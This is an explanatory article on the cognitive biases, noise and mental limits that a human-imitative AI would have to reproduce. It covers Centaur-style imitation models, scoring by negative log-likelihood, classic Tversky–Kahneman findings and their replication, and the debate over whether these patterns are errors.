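# Human cognitive biases and limits as an obstacle to modelling and building human-imitative AI

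## What is human-imitative AI, and what would it have to imitate?

Human-imitative AI is the aim of building a machine that thinks enough like a person to seem like one mentally, if not physically. The name comes from Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. He used it in a 2019 essay in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", partly to argue that AI research should not treat imitating humans as its main goal.

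The aim of building machines that imitate people is much older than the term "human-imitative AI". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell its answers from a person's. *The Turing Trap* (2022), an article on the promise and dangers of human-like AI, traces the goal of matching human intelligence back to that test.

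People are hard to imitate because they make mistakes, often the same ones, and answer the same question differently on different days. They also work with limited memory, attention and time. A machine that got every sum right in a millisecond would fail Turing's test. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, describe the target as human behaviour "including its errors, variance, and the factors that shape it". A faithful imitation therefore has to make the mistakes people make, about as often as they make them.

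### Answers, processes and considered judgements

Suppose a shop sells an £80 jacket at 20% off and then takes a further 10% off at the till. A shopper in a hurry adds the two discounts to get 30% and expects to pay £56. The correct price is £57.60, because the second discount applies to £64, not £80.

A machine could imitate this shopper in three ways. It could reproduce her answer, £56. It could reproduce the process that led to it, adding the percentages because that is quicker. Or it could give the judgement she would reach on reflection, £57.60, which is presumably what she would want from an assistant that paid her bills.

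Answers are the easiest of these to check, since anyone can record and compare them. The best-known attempt to imitate them is Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur and describes a model that predicts and simulates behaviour across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind.

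Critics object to inferring from a model's human-like answers that it reaches them by a human-like process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's replication of human behaviour as a sign that it shares mechanisms with human thought. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) train models of the same type but decline to call them theories of cognition. They point out that such models do not specify a mechanism, whereas older hand-built systems such as ACT-R and Soar specify the parts of a mind and how they work together. They call an account that only reproduces the regularities in behaviour an "explanation from the outside", a phrase from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI.

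The difference matters because two processes can give the same answers to every question asked so far and different answers to the next one. A machine that always added discounts would match the hurried shopper's answer about the jacket. But given 50% off and then another 50% off, it would calculate that the jacket was free, while a real shopper would probably notice that something was wrong.

The considered judgement is harder to identify, because there may be no record of it. Nobody asked the shopper to check her sum, for example. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, make a related distinction between human intelligence and human psychology. A machine might be as capable as a person without having a person's habits of mind, and someone who asks for "human-like" AI may want either the capability or the habits.

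### Norms, biases, noise, heuristics and limits

Calling £56 a mistake requires a standard of correct reasoning, which psychologists call a norm. Here the norm is arithmetic. In studies of judgement it is usually logic, probability theory or expected utility, the rule of choosing the option with the highest total value when each outcome is weighted by its probability. Where no norm applies, answers can vary without any of them being an error, as when two friends disagree about which jacket looks better.

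A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm in a predictable direction. For example, adding successive percentage discounts together always makes the final price too low. A more familiar example is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue a fruitless project because they have already put money, time or effort into it. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a review of the tests psychologists use, cites a list by Baron of 53 biases.

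Noise is variation without a direction. Jason Collins, in a blog post about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on noise, explains it with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time is noisy. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of one financial firm and received very different quotes, although the staff were supposed to follow the same guidelines. Noise also occurs within one person. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* reports that doctors who review the same case a second time often disagree with their own first opinion.

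Bias and noise add up in a simple way. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer specialists, sets out the formula from the later book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If shoppers' guesses at the jacket's price average £56, the bias is £1.60. If the guesses scatter around that average with a standard deviation of £2, the mean squared error is 2.56 + 4 = 6.56, and most of it is noise. The same article divides noise into two parts. One comes from stable differences between judges, such as one doctor always marking out a larger area for radiation than a colleague. The other comes from how a judge handles particular cases, and includes passing influences such as fatigue.

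A human-imitative AI has to reproduce both systematic bias and random error, in different mixtures for different people, whereas an engineer who wants accuracy would like to remove both. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* compared people's probability estimates with the answers that probability theory requires. The more reflective participants consistently gave slightly too little weight to how common each possibility was to begin with, so their average answer was further from the correct one. Less reflective participants made larger errors, but their average could be closer, apparently because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. A single scale from less to more biased could not represent both groups.

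A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that uses little information or computation. Adding successive discounts together is one example. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* gives another, the chess player's rule of controlling the centre of the board. It points out that people apply some heuristics deliberately and others involuntarily, as when a doctor fixes on the most striking feature of a case and never adjusts. A heuristic is not in itself an error. With discounts of 2% and 3%, adding gives 5%, which is close enough to the true figure of 4.94% for a shopper. The rule does badly only when the discounts are large, so a human-imitative AI has to reproduce both the rule and the conditions under which it fails.

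One reason people use such rules is that they have cognitive limits, which are bounds on what they can remember, attend to or work out in the time available. For example, a person may forget a phone number because somebody speaks to them while they are dialling. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* describes the standard view in psychology, which is that people use heuristics because they can process only part of the information in front of them. Computers have different limits. The experimental sessions in Centaur's training data have a median length of 4,183 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of the models that Oh and Gobet trained could take in 32,768 tokens at once. Such a model has access to the exact wording of nearly any one session in full, which no participant had.

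### Imitation as a measurable task

All of this fits into one requirement. For a given situation, a given person and a given history, the imitator should assign to each possible response the probability with which that person would make it:

P(response | situation, person, what went before)

Oh and Gobet split the information in a typical experiment into four parts: the instructions, the material shown so far (including the current question), the feedback on earlier answers, and the participant's earlier choices. The model must predict the participant's next choice from these.

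Psych-201, the data set behind the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, holds nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, the participant sees compound words and presses one key if the word exists in English and another if it does not. In the printed example, the participant rejects "bunkpunk" and "westscheme", accepts "bloodshed", and wrongly rejects "seaplane". A good imitator would give that last response some probability, whereas a model of correct English alone would give it almost none.

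Researchers usually score such predictions by negative log-likelihood. For each response, take the probability *p* that the model gave to what the person actually did, take its natural logarithm, and change the sign. Then average over all *N* responses:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better, and scores are in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* options scores ln *k*, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four.

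Go back to the jacket, and suppose that 85% of people answer £56 and the other 15% answer £57.60. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 85% has an expected score of −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.15), which comes to 0.42. Other models do worse:

| Model | Probability given to the wrong answer | Expected score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the public | 85% | 0.42 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.69 |
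| Almost always errs | 99% | 0.70 |
| Almost always correct | 1% | 3.92 |

The excellent reasoner in the bottom row is by far the worst imitator. The model that almost always errs does no better than a coin flip. Its loss is almost zero for each of the 85 people in 100 who get the price wrong, but 4.61 nats for each of the 15 who get it right. Counting correct predictions would not reveal this penalty, because the models in the first and third rows would both pick £56 as the likelier answer and both be right 85% of the time.

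No model can beat 0.42 here if all it has is the question. The score is lowest exactly when the model's probability equals the true proportion, and what remains is the unpredictability of the responses themselves. This best achievable prediction is the noise ceiling. (It is a ceiling on performance, even though on this scale a better performance is a lower number.)

The best possible score depends on what information the model has. If the 15% are careful people who would always get the price right, a model with enough information about each person could push the score towards zero. But if every shopper has an 85% chance of slipping on any given day, and nothing observable predicts the slip, no model can do better than 0.42. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) makes the general point that a theory's prediction error combines error that a better model could remove with noise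 that the known features leave unexplained. Some of that noise may come from stable personal traits that a model could account for with more data.

With real data nobody knows the true proportions, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) does this with a lookup table, which predicts the response to each problem from the recorded responses to that same problem. This works well only when many people have answered each problem. A theory's completeness is the share of the predictable variation that it captures. In the jacket example, a coin flip scores 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.42, so a theory that scored 0.50 would be about 71% complete.

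*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) sets upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. Its models made the same predictions for everyone who saw the same faces, but those people disagreed with one another, so even an ideal model could not have matched them all. The best single prediction for the group is the average of the participants' rankings. An average that includes the person being tested gives the upper bound, and one that leaves that person out gives the lower bound. Oh and Gobet propose a third method, which uses a trained model's own score as the estimate, but they trust it only for the kinds of experiment the model was trained on.

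Simulating a whole run of responses is a harder test than predicting the next one. In ordinary scoring, the model always sees what the person really did up to that point. Binz and colleagues also fed Centaur's own responses back into it and compared whole runs with those of human participants. Small errors can build up in such a run. The comparison also shows whether a model reproduces the variation among individuals or only an average that may not resemble any real person.

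### How a language model learns to imitate

Most current attempts start from a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's billions of parameters until it predicts the next word well across a vast collection of text. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains this procedure for psychologists. The result is called a base model. Pretraining minimises the same negative log-likelihood as above, computed over words, so a base model already imitates, in a sense, what people write, but not what they do in an experiment.

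Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of data. To make Centaur, its developers left the parameters of the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged and added a small set of new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained these on the experimental transcripts and counted only errors in predicting the human responses, so that the model was not also trained to complete the instructions.

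Post-training, often a form of fine-tuning, is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Its usual purpose is to make the model follow requests and give correct answers. On the jacket question, that means moving probability from £56, which scores 0.42, to £57.60, which scores 3.92. Binz and colleagues (2026) use the term "behavioural alignment" for the similarity between a model's responses and people's. They distinguish it from alignment in the sense common in AI safety, which concerns whether a model complies with human preferences and values.

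### Three difficulties

The 85% in the jacket example is invented. To build a real imitator, somebody has to measure how often people err, on which questions and by how much, after settling which norm defines an error. The measurements must also hold outside the original experiment, for other people, other wordings and higher stakes. A designer with a perfect model of human error must still decide how to use it, since an assistant that is paying the bill should not give the £56 answer that is right for a simulated shopper.

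## Which reasoning errors has psychology established, and how firmly?

Much of what psychologists know about systematic errors of judgement comes from experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started publishing in the early 1970s. They would write a short question whose answers could be judged against a norm, give it to a class of students and count the answers. Other researchers have since repeated many of the experiments. The best-known errors have nearly always appeared in the same direction, but their size changes with the wording, the participants and the stakes. Builders of human-imitative AI therefore can't assume that the published counts will apply in other settings.

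### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for groups that started from 10 and 45% for groups that started from 65.

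The random starting numbers carried no information about the United Nations, so the two median estimates should have been the same. Instead, starting numbers 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart. Psychologists call this error anchoring. People start from an initial value and adjust too little. The article gives no sample size for the wheel experiment, but it reports that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

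An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and guessed upwards from that partial product, which was larger when the numbers were in descending order.

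### Framing

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the disease problem, in which the United States expects an outbreak to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option.

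A second group of 155 students read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain, while the other gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

Expected utility does not forbid either choice, since a person may reasonably like or dislike risk. It does require the same preference when the outcomes are the same, so the error lies in the switch. Each student saw only one version, which means that nobody was individually inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have changed their answer with the wording. (Whether "200 saved" and "400 die" really mean the same thing to a reader is part of a wider dispute over which of these patterns are errors at all.)

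A less famous problem from the same article leaves less room for argument. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

When people chose between a sure gain and a risky one, and between a sure loss and a risky one, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which almost nobody chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the experimenters did the adding for a separate group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

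### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to judge whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer.

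It cannot be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can never be more probable than the first:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Choosing the combination is known as the conjunction fallacy. The researchers had expected people to avoid it when they saw both descriptions together. When people still made the error, the researchers tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations". The table gives the error rate in several versions of the Linda problem.

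| Task | Participants | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements about Linda | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements about Linda | 32 doctoral students of decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements from 1 to 9 | 119 people | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 people | 57% |
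| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 people | 56% |
| Rate both statements from 1 to 9 | 64 social science graduates trained in statistics | 36% |

Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. The "whether or not" wording spells out the broader meaning. It lowered the error rate, but a majority still made the mistake. Statistical training did not help doctoral students who had to find the relevant pair in a list of eight statements, but most trained graduates answered correctly when the two statements were in plain view.

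Doctors made the same mistake about patients' symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists descriptions of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom (shortness of breath and partial paralysis, for example) above the unusual symptom alone. Sixty of the 62 doctors asked about it said they had read each symptom as one among several, so they had not misread the list.

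Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, ran the Linda problem with small financial incentives and found significantly fewer errors than in the 1983 experiments. The error rate fell further when people discussed the question in pairs or threes. Since people talk to each other before many real decisions, an imitator that made this error 85% of the time would exaggerate human error in many settings.

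### Neglect of base rates

A base rate is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case comes in. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a question about base rates. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about them?

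Bayes' rule gives the answer. It divides the probability of having the disease and testing positive by the probability of testing positive for any reason. The question does not state how often the test detects the disease when it is there, so assume that it always does:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.001}{0.05095} \approx 0.02$$

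The problem is easier to solve by counting people. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so only one of the about 51 people with a positive result is ill.

Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report how participants estimated the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The right answer was 2%, which 18% of them gave, while 45% answered 95%, nearly fifty times too high. Those who answered 95% seem to have mistaken the chance that a healthy person tests negative for the chance they were asked about.

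This result has held up over four decades. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put nearly the same question to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States and told them that the test catches every case. The median and lower quartile were both 95%, so at least three-quarters of the practitioners answered 95% or more. If anything, the error was more common than in 1978, although more than half of these practitioners were still in training and the samples are not really comparable.

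The practitioners also overestimated probabilities in realistic cases, but apparently for a different reason. They gave a 45-year-old woman with no special risk of breast cancer a 5% chance of having it before any test, against an evidence-based figure of 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram they said 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. In the artificial question they ignored the correct base rate they had been given, whereas here they had to supply their own, and it was far too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same problem among 414 doctors in Istanbul, whose median estimate before testing was 10%.

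How well people update from their first estimate varies by test. For urine infections, Morgan and colleagues used practitioners' estimates before and after a positive result to calculate how much weight they gave it, and the median weight matched the evidence exactly. An imitator with a single "neglect of base rates" setting would get this wrong, because these practitioners updated well from inaccurate starting estimates.

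How the problem is presented also matters a great deal. Johnson and Tubau describe a version in which participants read about 1,000 Americans, one of whom has the disease, and say how many of those who test positive are really ill; 72% answered correctly. They also note that some people make the opposite mistake and answer with the base rate alone, ignoring the test result.

People can give evidence too much weight in one problem and too little in another. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people read character sketches from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, so participants should have relied on the proportion of engineers in the group. Instead they put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether the group contained 70 engineers or 30. The same article discusses problems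 about coloured balls in an urn, where people make too little of good evidence. After a sample of 12 red balls and 8 white ones, the correct odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1, but people typically give odds much closer to even.

### The selection task

In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic test that needs no probabilities. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, D, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

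The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 does not need checking, because the rule does not require even numbers to have vowels behind them. When Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) pooled results from 128 participants, only five had chosen the right pair. Fifty-nine had chosen the equivalents of the A and the 4, and 42 the equivalent of the A alone.

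Changing the content can make the task far easier. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked Florida students to imagine that they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of the 40 students, 29 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though none of the 40 solved the abstract version. The two problems have the same logical form, so a model that predicted errors from form alone would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

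### Why people might make these errors

Kahneman's own explanation, developed with Shane Frederick in 2002, is attribute substitution. Faced with a hard question, people answer an easier one that comes to mind, usually without noticing. In the Linda problem, they replace "How probable is this?" with "How much does this sound like her?" Substitution occurs only when the answer to the real question is hard to reach, a related answer comes to mind easily, and the person fails to catch the swap.

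The evidence for this is suggestive. Tversky and Kahneman had separate participants rank the statements about Linda by how well she resembled a typical member of each group. The average rankings for resemblance and for probability had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was above 0.95 for each of the doctors' five cases. But these are correlations between group averages, and averaging hides most of the differences between people. The results are consistent with everyone substituting resemblance for probability, but also with many people doing so and the rest answering more or less at random. An AI that imitates people would need to be different in each case.

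Substitution also does not explain some of the errors. People who saw the wheel of fortune had no easier question about the United Nations to answer, and it is hard to say what easier question people are answering when they turn over the 4.

Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* gives a broader account, which distinguishes effortless intuition from deliberate reasoning, now widely known as System 1 and System 2. System 1 produces an answer, which System 2 may check or simply accept. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. A moment's checking shows that this would make the total $1.20, and that the ball must cost 5 cents. On this account, transparent wording helps because it makes errors easier to detect through deliberate reasoning.

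The main objection to the two-system view is that the features assigned to each system do not reliably go together, as David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). System 1 is meant to be fast, effortless, unconscious and unintentional, and System 2 slow, effortful, conscious and intentional. But an experienced driver changes gear intentionally and with hardly any effort, which combines features of both. Evidence about timing also poses a problem for the view. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) made people answer reasoning problems immediately, under time pressure and while remembering something else, and then let them think again. Those who ended up with the right answer had usually given it the first time, so deliberation often had nothing to correct.

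Thinking harder doesn't always help either. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two written arguments. One correctly explained why Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and the other argued the reverse because she resembles a feminist. Most of the students (65%) found the incorrect argument more convincing.

The two-system account is still a handy description of many experiments, but it doesn't give probabilities. An imitator needs the probability that a particular person will stop and check their answer to a particular question, and the probability that checking will lead them to the right answer.

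### How well the findings replicate

In the 2010s, many published results in psychology failed to replicate in new samples. The classic errors of judgement replicated better than most.

Researchers usually compare results by an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The first Many Labs project, by Klein and colleagues (2014), repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its four anchoring questions produced effects from about 1.2 to 2.4, all larger than the original study's 0.93. The disease problem also replicated, but its effect fell from 1.13 to about 0.6. The gap between the two wordings was a little under 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment.

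A follow-up, published by Klein and colleagues in 2018, tested another framing problem from the 1981 article, in which people are more willing to drive across town to save $5 on a $15 item than on a $125 one. In the original, 68% would make the trip for the cheap item and 29% for the expensive one. In the replication, with thousands of participants, the figures were about half and about a third. The effect is real, but less than half as large in percentage points as it first appeared.

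Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) did something similar for prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. They gave the original choice problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though the effects were often weaker and differed between countries. More recently, Mayiwar and colleagues preregistered their analysis, fixing it before they saw the data, and repeated nine problems from a 1972 paper on judging probability by resemblance. Eight replicated.

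Other well-known effects did not replicate as well. Many Labs tested two kinds of priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to change a later judgement. A faint picture of money had once appeared to make people more favourable to free markets (*d* = 0.80), and a small American flag had appeared to make them more conservative (*d* = 0.50). Both effects were close to zero in the new samples. Ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, had an average effect of about 0.6 in an earlier survey of the literature, but a registered replication across 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 (Hagger and colleagues, 2016). Ego depletion had also supported the idea that System 2 gets tired, so its failure to replicate weakens that part of the two-system account.

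The usual explanation for these failures is publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often leave the dull ones unpublished. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and many laboratories test it with 20 people in each of two groups. With samples that small, a result has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, and only about one laboratory in seven would get a result that large, by luck. If only those laboratories publish, every published paper will overstate the effect by at least a factor of two, even though each reports its data honestly.

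Tversky and Kahneman had described the underlying mistake in 1974, when they noted that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and greatly overestimated how replicable their results were. Kahneman made the same mistake himself, conceding in 2017 that the chapter on priming in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had relied on studies that were too small.

The disease problem and the Linda problem were less exposed to this kind of inflation, because their effects were large enough to show up in an ordinary class of students. The effects could still shrink, as the disease problem's did. Textbook writers naturally pick the most dramatic version of a question, which is likely to be dramatic partly by chance.

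### A reliable direction is not a reliable size

Building a human-imitative AI requires knowing the size of a reasoning error as well as its direction. For many other purposes, the direction is enough. A hospital that knows its doctors overestimate the meaning of a positive test can train them, or print the right figure on the result, without knowing whether they are off by a factor of ten or fifty.

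The disease problem shows how much this can cost. Imagine an imitator that has learned the 1981 percentages and expects 72% of people to choose the certain option when the wording is about lives saved, and 22% when it is about deaths. Suppose that the true figures for the people it now has to predict are 64% and 36%, which is roughly what the Many Labs effect implies. The imitator has the direction right in both cases. Scored by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, it does as follows:

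| Wording | Imitator using the 1981 figures | Coin flip | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
| Deaths | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

It does worse than a coin flip on the version about deaths. Averaged over both versions, it does barely better than a coin flip and captures only 17% of the variation that a perfect model could predict. A cautious imitator that used only the direction of the effect, and predicted 60% and 40%, would score 0.657 and capture about 91%.

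## Are these patterns errors, or sensible use of a limited mind?

The size of an error depends on what the right answer is, and psychologists disagree about that. Arithmetic and probability theory don't account for the effort of working an answer out. The shopper who expected her jacket to cost £56 will pay £57.60 at the till regardless, so her slip makes almost no difference to her, while avoiding it would have taken several seconds of mental arithmetic. Her mistake in arithmetic may therefore have been sensible by a standard that counts her time.

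### What a mind can hold

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it, an idea he called bounded rationality. One consequence is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the remaining five.

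Psychologists have measured some of the mind's limits. In 1956 George Miller put the number of items that people can hold in mind for a moment at seven, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan lowered the figure to about four in 2001, for tasks in which people can't repeat the items to themselves or group them. The digits 1, 0, 6, 6, 1, 9, 4, 5 are eight items, but anyone who groups them into the dates 1066 and 1945 has only two things to remember. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), which looks for bottlenecks in problem-solving, cites both papers.

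Attention has similar limits. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm found in 1988 that people can follow only about four or five moving objects among others that look the same. People who watch for two targets in a rapid stream of letters often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first.

The disease question that doctors get wrong shows how quickly a problem can exceed such limits. Before the final division, the solver has to work out four numbers from the three given (the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate): the share of healthy people, two products and their sum. Nobody needs to hold all seven at once, and pencil and paper would help, but a person doing it in their head has little spare capacity.

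### Natural frequencies

Presenting the numbers differently removes much of this work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her life. Ten had a certain disease, and eight of those ten had a particular symptom. So did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only two of these counts to estimate the chance that he has the disease:

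8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

She can ignore how common the disease is, because the counts of eight and 95 already reflect it. Ignoring this base rate would be a mistake if she had to combine percentages instead.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They come from a single sample and have not been converted to percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to learn from natural frequencies, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. On this view, doing badly on a test that uses percentages doesn't show that people can't reason about probability.

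They tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, using 15 problems in four versions. The standard versions gave all three figures, and the short versions gave only the two needed for the final division. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method.

| Form of the numbers | Standard version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
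| Probabilities | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 46% correct | 50% correct |

Frequencies nearly tripled the success rate in the standard version. But shortening the calculation also helped people working with probabilities, so at least part of the benefit of frequencies comes from having less arithmetic to do. In a second experiment, 15 students did no better with "1% of women" than with a 1% probability for one woman, so mentioning a group of people apparently did not help without whole-number counts.

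Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found a similar success rate among physicians, 46% of whom gave the right answer when the numbers were frequencies. Most success rates are lower. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found an average of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies raised the average sixfold, but three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong, so an unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation for base-rate neglect.

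### Was the norm wrong?

Gigerenzer also objected to the norm itself. On one interpretation, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases. Asking for the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller then makes no sense, so no answer about Linda can break the rules of probability.

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) describe an experiment that tests this defence with events that do repeat. They asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland on a randomly chosen day. In 49% of cases, people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts. Asking for a number of days out of 100 instead of a probability made little difference.

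Kahneman and Tversky argued in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), their reply to Gigerenzer, that people do make judgements about single events, that these judgements can contradict each other, and that some of the biases they had documented already concerned frequencies. Navarrete and Mandel acknowledge in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016) that Kahneman and Tversky had noticed the advantage of frequencies before Gigerenzer took it up. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1983 article, a frequency version reduced the conjunction fallacy without eliminating it. Costello and Watts report similar results from later experiments, with error rates typically falling from over 80% to between 20% and 40%.

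The objection about norms is stronger for Wason's selection task. Suppose you want to know whether a certain berry gives people a rash. You would probably question people who have eaten it and people who have a rash. Questioning thousands of people without a rash, in case one has eaten the berry, would be logically sound but mostly a waste of time. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that when both properties are rare, the most informative cards are the equivalents of the A and the 4. People choose this pair most often, which is wrong in the four-card task but sensible for many questions outside the laboratory.

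Framing effects can also be defended this way. A reader of the disease problem might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two descriptions would then mean different things, and it would be consistent to choose differently under each. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording included "exactly", though other researchers have since found that it persists.

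### Charging for thought

Lieder and Griffiths offer a norm that includes the cost of thinking. Expected utility says which action is best, however long it takes to find. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, looks instead for the best mental procedure *h* among those that a human brain can carry out:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( E[\text{value of the result}] - E[\text{cost of using } h] \big)$$

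A procedure takes time and ties up memory and attention, all of which a person could have used for something else. The list of possible procedures matters as much as these demands. It might include counting and remembering, for example, but not applying Bayes' rule.

A researcher who uses the method goes through five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
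2. Make assumptions about which mental operations are available, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Work out which procedure gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are realistic enough.

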